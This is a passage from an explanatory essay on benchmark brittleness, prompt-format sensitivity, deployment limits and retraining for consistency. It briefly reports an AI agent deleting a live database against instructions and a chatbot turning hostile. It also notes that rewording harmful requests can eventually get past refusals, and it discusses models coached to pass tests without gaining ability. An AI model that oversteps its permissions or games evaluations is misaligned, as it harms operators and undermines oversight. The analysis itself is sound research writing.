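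Most of the difference between the two types of request appears during review. Among the drafts, 19 percent of the termination memos and 26 percent of the notice memos were defective. The lawyers removed nearly all the defects from the termination memos but only about two thirds from the notice memos, which left 0.5 percent and 9 percent defective. A firm that scored only the drafts might have treated the two uses as similar risks.

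The supported result covers termination-clause memos produced by this version of the application and checked with this review procedure. It doesn't cover unreviewed drafts, another office or a later version of the model. It also doesn't confirm the developer's benchmark score, which the firm no longer needs for this decision.

Under this rule, a firm that tests too few cases will often reject uses that are safe enough. With 200 requests, a use can pass with at most one defective memo, so a use with a true defect rate of 1 percent, a third of the limit, would pass only about 40 percent of the time. With 500 requests, it could have up to eight defective memos and would pass about 93 percent of the time.

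### Drawing the boundary afterwards

After the notice requests fail, the firm may still want to use the model for some of that work. Reynolds allows this only if the firm specified the narrower use before the test. For example, the firm could have registered that if the memos failed, the application would offer only search suggestions on notice files. The firm may not look through the 200 results and limit use to the kinds of requests that happened to pass.

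A group of memos can have no defects by chance. Suppose the true defect rate is 9 percent for every kind of notice request, and the firm sorts the 200 memos into ten groups of 20 by industry. Each group has a 15 percent chance of having no defects, so the chance that at least one group has none is about 81 percent. The firm might then approve the application for restaurants, for example, where its true defect rate is still 9 percent. Even if the firm had checked only that group, finding no defects in 20 memos would be compatible with a rate of up to 14 percent.

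The firm may still investigate restaurants. To do so, it would write down the new rule, draw new restaurant requests and test the model on them. A company that limits its product to the prompt format that scored best needs a new test for the same reason.

Registering the fallback in advance doesn't completely remove the problem, because a company could list 20 possible uses and one might pass by luck. In Reynolds's case, the firm tests four combinations of request and search results separately, without controlling the chance that at least one passes wrongly. He also accepts that an evaluator can make almost any claim pass by narrowing it enough, and suggests asking whether the narrower claim is still useful enough to justify the policy.

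### Limits on use in regulated fields

The European Union's AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires instructions that state the level of accuracy and robustness the provider has tested, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. If a provider of recruitment software knew that its accuracy fell when applicants used an unusual layout, Article 13 would seem to require the provider to disclose this in the instructions.

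These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dates moved partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

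In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device for an intended use, which it judges mainly from the manufacturer's labeling and other statements. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorization covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs from one named camera. Naming the camera is much like fixing a prompt template, since it limits the input to the kind the manufacturer tested. A manufacturer needs a new review to make a major change to the intended use. Doctors can generally still use a device in ways its label doesn't cover, so the limit restricts the manufacturer more than it restricts them.

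An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the conditions its manufacturer designed it to drive in. These may include types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. Under the engineering society SAE International's standard classification, a highly automated car that reaches the edge of its domain must bring itself to a safe state without relying on a person.

A car can detect rain or consult a map, but no agreed list of features identifies when a prompt is outside a language model's tested range, and the agents' confidence ratings on τ-bench were mostly a poor warning of failure. Rabanser and colleagues add that a general agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. They still recommend that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into ordinary use. Setting these levels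 is practical for a product with a defined job, such as the insurer's claims sorter, but much less so for an assistant that accepts any request.

### Objections to narrowing

Limits on general assistants are hard to enforce. Telling the model to stay within its limits may not work, because the instruction is part of the prompt, and a brittle model may follow or ignore it depending on the wording. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Limits in the surrounding software are more dependable, since an agent can't delete a database if its account lacks permission. Some of these limits suit even a general chatbot. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had become hostile and erratic in long conversations, Microsoft capped their length. A program can count messages reliably, but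 deciding whether a question is medical or legal takes judgment, so some questions will get through a limit on topics.

Another objection is that tested formats may not resemble what people type. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that searches about 70,000 benchmark items for those relevant to a described use. An automatic judge rated 89 percent of the top 20 results at least partly relevant when the description was a broad topic such as law, but only 56 percent when it was a concrete request such as tips for winter gardening. The search may be worse at concrete requests, but the team suspects that benchmarks contain few items like them. The format of the items can also change how models rank. Models that came top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come almost last when they had to complete a passage.

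This is a good reason not to set a deployment's limits from benchmark formats alone. Reynolds's firm avoids the problem by sampling its own requests, and a company without past requests can run a pilot. Either way, the company has to repeat the sampling from time to time.

Narrowing may also give false comfort. If a model changes its answer because of a colon, it may be equally sensitive to something inside the permitted uses that nobody thought to vary. Testing a random sample of permitted requests catches common failures whatever their cause, but it can miss rare ones. Even if none of 200 memos had a dead citation, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. Brittleness outside the permitted uses is therefore a reason to test more thoroughly inside them, as Reynolds's firm does by adding irrelevant cases. If small changes of that kind alter many of the answers, no limit on the model's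 uses can be relied on to exclude the failures.

Narrowing a model's use also deprives people of whatever good it would have done, so the model should be compared with what they would do without it. Suppose the firm's lawyers leave defects in 12 percent of notice memos when they work without the application. Banning it because of its 9 percent rate would then increase the number of defective memos, although the firm might still consider dead citations worse than the errors its lawyers make. A fixed limit of 3 percent does not account for this comparison. Reynolds includes working without an assistant among the policies the firm should compare, and leaves the choice of limit to the firm.

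A firm can begin with something cheaper than a test with hundreds of requests. Reynolds suggests that a smaller firm could check the application against a modest number of closed files, run it for a while alongside ordinary work without using its output, and record any errors. These checks would support only narrow, conditional use, which the firm could widen as evidence accumulates.

### Brittle safety scores

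Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 98 percent of wordings, and another model answers a useful question correctly in 98 percent of wordings. The scores are equal, but they don't deserve equal confidence. Someone with an ordinary question usually asks it once and has a 2 percent chance of a wrong answer. Someone who wants harmful help can keep rewording the request. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

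$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

For refusals, the model's score in its worst format matters more than its average score. Limiting the permitted formats in the terms of use does little good, because people with bad intentions will ignore the terms. The company has to enforce the limit in software, for instance by checking the model's output or restricting who can use it.

Tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to attack a computer network, need the opposite treatment. On these tests a low score is reassuring, and the highest score across prompt formats matters most, because a capable attacker may find the format that produced it. A model that fails such a test under nine prompts and passes under the tenth probably has the ability.

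Averages can hide severe failures too. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. An agent with the most severe kind of violation on 1 percent of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. So does an agent with minor violations, which have a severity of 0.25, on 4 percent of tasks. The team also reports the frequency and severity of violations separately, and those figures are more useful than the combined score because they distinguish the two agents.

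A safety benchmark may also cover only a small part of how a model is used. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that grades general-purpose chatbots from Poor to Excellent on twelve kinds of hazard. The first version used single prompts in American English, although people have long conversations with such chatbots in many languages. The team says that the results apply only to the stated hazards and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. The software around a model can also affect its scores. One scaffold that Gringras tested moved some models' sycophancy scores by more than 16 points. A company can't limit a public chatbot to one message per conversation, so it needs further tests of how people use it.

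A brittle safety score doesn't always justify narrowing deployment. If a model sometimes refuses harmless requests because of their wording, users lose some help, and the company can weigh those refusals like any other wrong answers. Messing found that disagreement among judging models caused much more uncertainty on AILuminate than wording did. If such disagreement moves a score, the company needs a better judge first. A "safety" label can also mislead, because the failure may be one of ability too. The most common safety violation on τ-bench, for example, was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an airline would have to weigh by what the mistake costs.

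## When does retraining remove the brittleness, and what does it leave unproved?

Limits on use do little for a public assistant, because users will type whatever they like. The developer can instead retrain the model to give the same answer however people phrase or lay out a question. In published experiments, this works best for formats like those in the training data. Results on new formats and new tasks are mixed, and some retrained models gave more consistent but worse answers.

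### Training on many formats

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 1.20 when it is 0.3.

Ordinary fine-tuning often presents every example of a task in one template, and the model may come to depend on that template. The simplest remedy is to add copies of each example in other formats, with the same correct answer. Seleznyov and colleagues did this with up to 1,000 training examples from each of their 52 tasks, using the same kinds of formatting changes as in their tests. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added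 ones.

Another approach is to change the prompt during training, as Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) do in *PAFT* (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning).

1. Ten language models write about 450 prompts for the task, some after seeing examples written by people and some without.
2. The team sets 50 of the prompts aside for testing and keeps 400 for training.
3. The training program draws a training prompt at random and uses it for a few steps in a row, four by default.
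4. It then draws another prompt, and continues until it has gone through the training data three times.

Each example appears with at most three prompts, so the training set doesn't grow. But the whole run uses many prompts, and no single one predicts the answer.

### Penalizing disagreement

Both methods reward correct answers in each format separately. A consistency loss also compares the answers. For two versions of a question with the same correct answer $y$, the loss that Seleznyov and colleagues tested is

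$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(p_1, y) + \text{CE}(p_2, y) + \beta\,\text{JS}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers under the two formats, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With $m$ as their average,

$$\text{JS}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_1(k)\log\frac{p_1(k)}{m(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_2(k)\log\frac{p_2(k)}{m(k)}.$$

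Suppose a question has two options and A is correct. The table shows the loss in three situations, with $\beta = 1$.

| Probability of A, format 1 | Probability of A, format 2 | Cross-entropy, both formats | Disagreement penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.41 | 0 | 2.41 |

The penalty is zero in the last row even though the model prefers the wrong answer in both formats. Only the cross-entropy terms push the model toward the right answer, and computing them requires an answer key.

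In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) train a model without an answer key. Their program asks the model the same question in 4 to 15 formats. If the model gives the same answer in more than half of them, the program treats that answer as correct. Otherwise it skips the question. Training then raises the probability of the majority answer in every format. An extra loss term selects the formats in which the model gave the majority answer most confidently and pulls the others toward their average.

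How well this works depends on how often the majority answer is right. In the untrained Qwen2.5-3B model, 93.9 percent of questions had a majority answer, but those answers scored only 59.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The method therefore teaches the model many of its own mistakes.

### Five studies, different answers

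Seleznyov and colleagues report the most discouraging results. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy substantially, but it reduced the spread between the best and worst formats on only one of eight models. The spread did not change significantly on six models and grew on one. Training with the consistency loss gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than plain fine-tuning on varied formats.

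PAFT looks far better. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on five reading and reasoning tests and tested it on the 50 prompts they had set aside. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 61.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points across prompts. Fine-tuning with one prompt written by a person raised the average to 81.9 percent and reduced the standard deviation to 4.8 points. With PAFT, the average was 87.5 percent and the standard deviation 1.3 points. (These PAFT figures are for the default setting. The paper's headline row combines results from different settings on different tests, but its figures differ little from these.) Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so training prompts.

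Hejabi and colleagues mainly measure agreement, the chance that two formats chosen at random produce the same answer. Across 11 datasets, their method raised Qwen2.5-3B's agreement by 11.6 points and its average F1 by 8.9. Training on the majority vote alone raised them by 11.7 and 8.4 points, so the vote seems to account for most of the improvement.

Asking for a different kind of answer is a larger change of format. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They counted a question as solved in one form if the model answered at least two of three paraphrases correctly. After GLM4-9B was trained on all four forms, the share of new questions it solved in all four was 19.6 percent, up from 12.1 percent. With only 30 percent of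 the training questions rewritten, the share was 17 to 18 percent.

Some of that gain is greater ability to answer without options, and some is greater consistency. Fill-in-the-blank was the hardest of the four forms. Among the questions the model solved in that form, the share it also solved in the other three rose from 49 percent (12.1 / 24.8) to 60 percent (19.6 / 32.5). The model still failed the other 40 percent in at least one easier form.

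In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) ran the hardest test, training four models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with new tasks and templates. Mixing many templates at random raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on one, but didn't reliably make answers to individual questions steadier. The consistency loss gave the best results of any method on Llama-3.1-8B but did badly on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it reduced disagreement the most for templates used in training, but this advantage disappeared on the new tasks.

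Sadrieh attributes part of the brittleness to how training combines different phrasings of a question. Each phrasing produces a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57 percent of the weights, and averaging them canceled about a fifth of the total push. Sadrieh's method discards the smallest gradients, finds the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the gradients in that direction. If four phrasings push a weight by +0.6, +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, ordinary training moves it in proportion to the average of all four, +0.2, while Sadrieh's method uses the average of the two positive gradients, +0.55.

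This roughly halved the variation in answers to the same question on the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, but the advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, whose added weights don't combine as cleanly. But only the large models were trained with LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of size.

### Why the results differ

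| Study | Model size (billions of parameters) | Formats in the test | Tasks in the test | Main result for stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seleznyov and colleagues | 1–9 | Drawn from the same components as in training | Same as in training | Smaller spread on 1 model of 8 |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 | New prompts by the same ten models | Same as in training | Standard deviation of 1.3 points, against 4.8 with one prompt |
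| Hejabi and colleagues | 3 | Mostly those used in training | Mostly the same | Agreement up 11.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 8–32 | The four forms used in training | Same benchmarks | Solved in every form: 12.1 to 19.6 percent |
| Sadrieh | 0.6–8 | New templates | New tasks | Variation halved on 2 models of 4 |

Seleznyov and colleagues started from untrained models that were already fairly steady, with standard deviations of at most 4.5 points when the team compared option probabilities. PAFT started from 8.4 points, so it had more variation to remove. Finding no significant change also does not prove that training had no effect.

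Held-out formats don't fully explain the differences between studies. PAFT's test prompts were new, but the ten language models that wrote them also wrote the training prompts, so the two sets probably resemble each other. Hejabi and colleagues ran a stricter test on four datasets, training on the first five or ten formats and testing on the last five. Performance and agreement generally improved, and more training formats usually helped. But Seleznyov and colleagues found little gain even when the test formats came from the same pool as the training formats, so novelty can't explain that result. Seleznyov's team varied punctuation and labels, while the other teams mostly varied wording or the kind of question. Training may help more with changes in wording.

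The choice of measure matters too, because a more accurate model looks steadier. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and its answers under two formats are independent of each other. If its accuracy in each format is $a$, the two answers agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Agreement is then 52 percent at an accuracy of 60 percent and 68 percent at 80 percent, a rise of 16 points, although the format affects the model as much as before. Some of the gain in agreement that Hejabi and colleagues report must come from higher accuracy in this way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, average F1 rose from 35 to 70 and agreement from 51 to 77 percent.

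Training can also raise agreement while lowering F1. On one of their datasets, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama-3.2-3B's agreement rose from 59 to 65 percent after training while its F1 fell from 35 to 30. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the same way, but by less. The majority answer was often wrong on this dataset, and the training spread it to the other formats.

A larger model size helps even without special training. Liu and colleagues divide the share of questions a model solves in every form by the share it solves in at least one. Retraining raised this ratio from 16 to 21 percent for GLM4-9B and from 29 to 33 percent for GLM4-32B, so the larger model scored higher before retraining than the smaller one did after. GLM4-32B, with 32 billion parameters, is the largest model that any of the five teams retrained, so the studies don't establish how much today's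 leading commercial models would gain.

### Remedies that leave the weights alone

A company that rents a commercial model usually can't control how it is trained. It may not need to, because Seleznyov and colleagues got steadier results from a simple correction to the model's output. The correction, batch calibration, assumes that a format can tilt a model toward one label on every question. The program runs a batch of questions, calculates the average log-probability of each label, and subtracts it. For question $i$ in a batch of $B$, the answer is

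$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{y}\left[\log p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\log p(y \mid x_k)\right].$$

Suppose a format makes a model favor "yes" on four yes-or-no questions. The table shows the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

| Question | Original difference | Original answer | After subtracting the average of 1.0 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Yes | 1.0 | Yes |
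| 2 | 1.4 | Yes | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | Yes | −0.5 | No |
| 4 | 0.1 | Yes | −0.9 | No |

Calibration raises the score from two to four out of four if the correct answers are yes, yes, no and no, but lowers it from four to two if all four are yes.

Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight, with almost no extra computation. To test its weakness, the team changed the data so that one label was correct 90 percent of the time. Its average rank among five methods then worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind ordinary prompting at 2.7. An insurer screening for rare fraud would face the same problem. The method also needs access to the label probabilities and works only for classification.

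Majority voting puts the same question to the model in several formats and returns the most common answer, so it needs only the written answers. Over ten tasks, voting cut the average gap between the best and worst scores from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, without changing accuracy. An earlier version that averaged probabilities over five formats reduced the spread for four of the eight open models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can distort an average more easily than it can change a vote.

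Voting across formats takes several times as much compute per question and makes sense only when answers are short enough to check whether they match. It can also entrench errors, much as training on the majority answer does. If a model has an independent 80 percent chance of being right in each of five formats, the majority answer is right 94 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent and the wrong answers are all the same, the majority answer is right only 32 percent of the time.

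### Coached models

If a model's score is higher or steadier after retraining, the model may have improved at the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, or may have become used to the test, or both. Schools have the same problem with coaching. In 1991 the education researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a large American school district that had switched to a new mathematics test. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year at the switch, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, the average was about half a school year below the result on the new one, so much of the recovery was specific to the new test.

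Liu and colleagues produced a similar result with a language model. As a control, they trained GLM4-9B only on extra multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on new multiple-choice questions rose from 47.7 to 53.2 percent. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the same questions, its accuracy fell from 24.8 to 22.6 percent, and on open-ended versions it stayed at 26.6 percent. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice score would have concluded that the model had learned something about the subjects.

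Researchers who study animal minds have long had to rule out this kind of explanation. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts tests of animal cognition for AI, explains that these researchers consider an animal's previous training and familiarity with the apparatus before crediting it with the skill being tested. They also use batteries of different tasks, because an animal is less likely to pass them all with a single trick.

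Familiarity with a test's format can make the score more accurate. A pupil who has never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet may lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and an hour of practice makes that pupil's score a better measure. Retraining may do the same for a model that knows the answers but handles lettered options badly. But we can't tell from a higher score alone whether this happened or the model just learned to score well on the test without getting better at the subject.

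Retraining also creates a different model, so earlier evaluations no longer apply to it. The extra multiple-choice training made GLM4-9B worse at filling in blanks. When Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned on varied formats from an outside dataset instead of the test tasks, accuracy fell below that of the original models. The five studies measured performance on ordinary language tasks, so they don't show whether a retrained model still refuses harmful requests as often as before. A developer has to repeat the refusal tests too, and a company may have to keep its limits on use until the results are in. Calibration and voting avoid some of this work because they don't change the model, although the company still has to test the new system as a whole.

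### A fair retest

Developers should keep whole kinds of change out of training, not just particular prompts. For instance, they can use typos to test a model trained on paraphrases, or new option labels to test one trained on new separators. Hejabi and colleagues describe an earlier method that trained only on paraphrased instructions and raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 percent on instructions with typos, replaced words and other unfamiliar changes. Sadrieh tested the same method on new tasks and templates and found that mixing templates did as well or better.

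The held-out test still has to resemble the training in some respects. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from business tasks, splits each group of tasks into five for training and five for testing. *GDPevo* notes that an improvement may only mean that the agent reused a template if training demonstrates the test procedure directly, and that a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn if training and test have nothing in common. The benchmark therefore specifies in advance what should transfer and what will change. For a brittle benchmark, knowledge of the subject and the habit of ignoring layout should transfer, while the layouts should be new.

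Accuracy must also hold up, because a model that answers A to every question is perfectly consistent. Sadrieh measures variation only on questions that the model gets right under at least one template, so the model gets no credit for failing every time. A control model is also useful. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on the same number of examples in a single format, so the comparison is good evidence that the variety of formats caused the gains. Sadrieh's models trained on many templates took more training steps than those trained on one, so extra training may explain some of their advantage.

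Finally, a claim about ability needs an outside criterion, which is a measure of the same ability that the training did not target. Koretz's study used the old mathematics test. For the homework app discussed earlier, the criterion could be teachers' marks on its answers to 500 questions from pupils. Suppose the developer trains the app's model on many benchmark formats and gets these results.

| Measure | Before | After |
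|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy in the trained formats | 70% | 78% |
| Gap between best and worst trained formats | 15 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy lost to typos, which training left out | 9 points | 8 points |
| Pupils' questions answered correctly | 58% | 59% |

Training has nearly removed the effect of the formats it included but has done little about typos. The standard error for the pupils' questions is about two points, so a one-point rise could easily be chance. The developer can fairly report a steadier benchmark score, but the eight-point rise is not evidence that the app has improved at pupils' mathematics.

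### Training every model before comparing them

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen propose that evaluators try to give all models the same preparation for a test if some are better prepared than others. Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

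*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines developers' growing practice of including data that resembles benchmark tasks when they first train a model. This is legitimate, unlike training on leaked test questions, but it distorts comparisons with models that had less practice. To correct for this, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. Most cases of emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly as models get larger, then disappeared. They argue that differences in practice may also explain why one family of models seems better than another.

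Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each of 61 models on a benchmark's training questions before scoring it on the test questions, and repeated this for 24 benchmarks. The rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better after fine-tuning. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put a random pair of models in the same order 76 percent of the time before and 88 percent after.

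The table of scores also became close to rank one, meaning that each score is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. If one model scores 80 and 40 on two benchmarks, for example, another might score 60 and 30. Zhang and colleagues recommend making the method a standard part of benchmarking.

Greater agreement between model rankings is encouraging if the benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing. It is less clearly good if they measure different abilities, because they should then rank models somewhat differently. A single number per model may reflect general ability, size or how well the model learns from fine-tuning, and agreement between rankings can't show which.

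Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the method measures what a model can achieve after adaptation, which suits a company that plans to fine-tune one. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still useful for judging a model that people will use without further training. Evaluators also need training data for every benchmark and the ability to fine-tune every model, but commercial developers often restrict fine-tuning.

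One variant needs no separate training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses one benchmark question for initial training, then has the model practice on the rest through reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. This made rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely, and on a reasoning benchmark it was more stable than ordinary fine-tuning. But the model practices on the same questions it is finally tested on, so its score doesn't show how well the practice carries over to new ones.

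Fine-tuning every model the same way doesn't guarantee that their ranking will hold when the prompt changes. In the PAFT experiments, Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned with one human-written prompt, and its scores on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, still had a standard deviation of 8 points across test prompts. Sadrieh found that changing the training template could move Qwen3-8B's average score by 8.4 points. If evaluators fine-tune every model in a single format, that format may decide some of the rankings. To find out, they would have to repeat both the training and the test in several formats.
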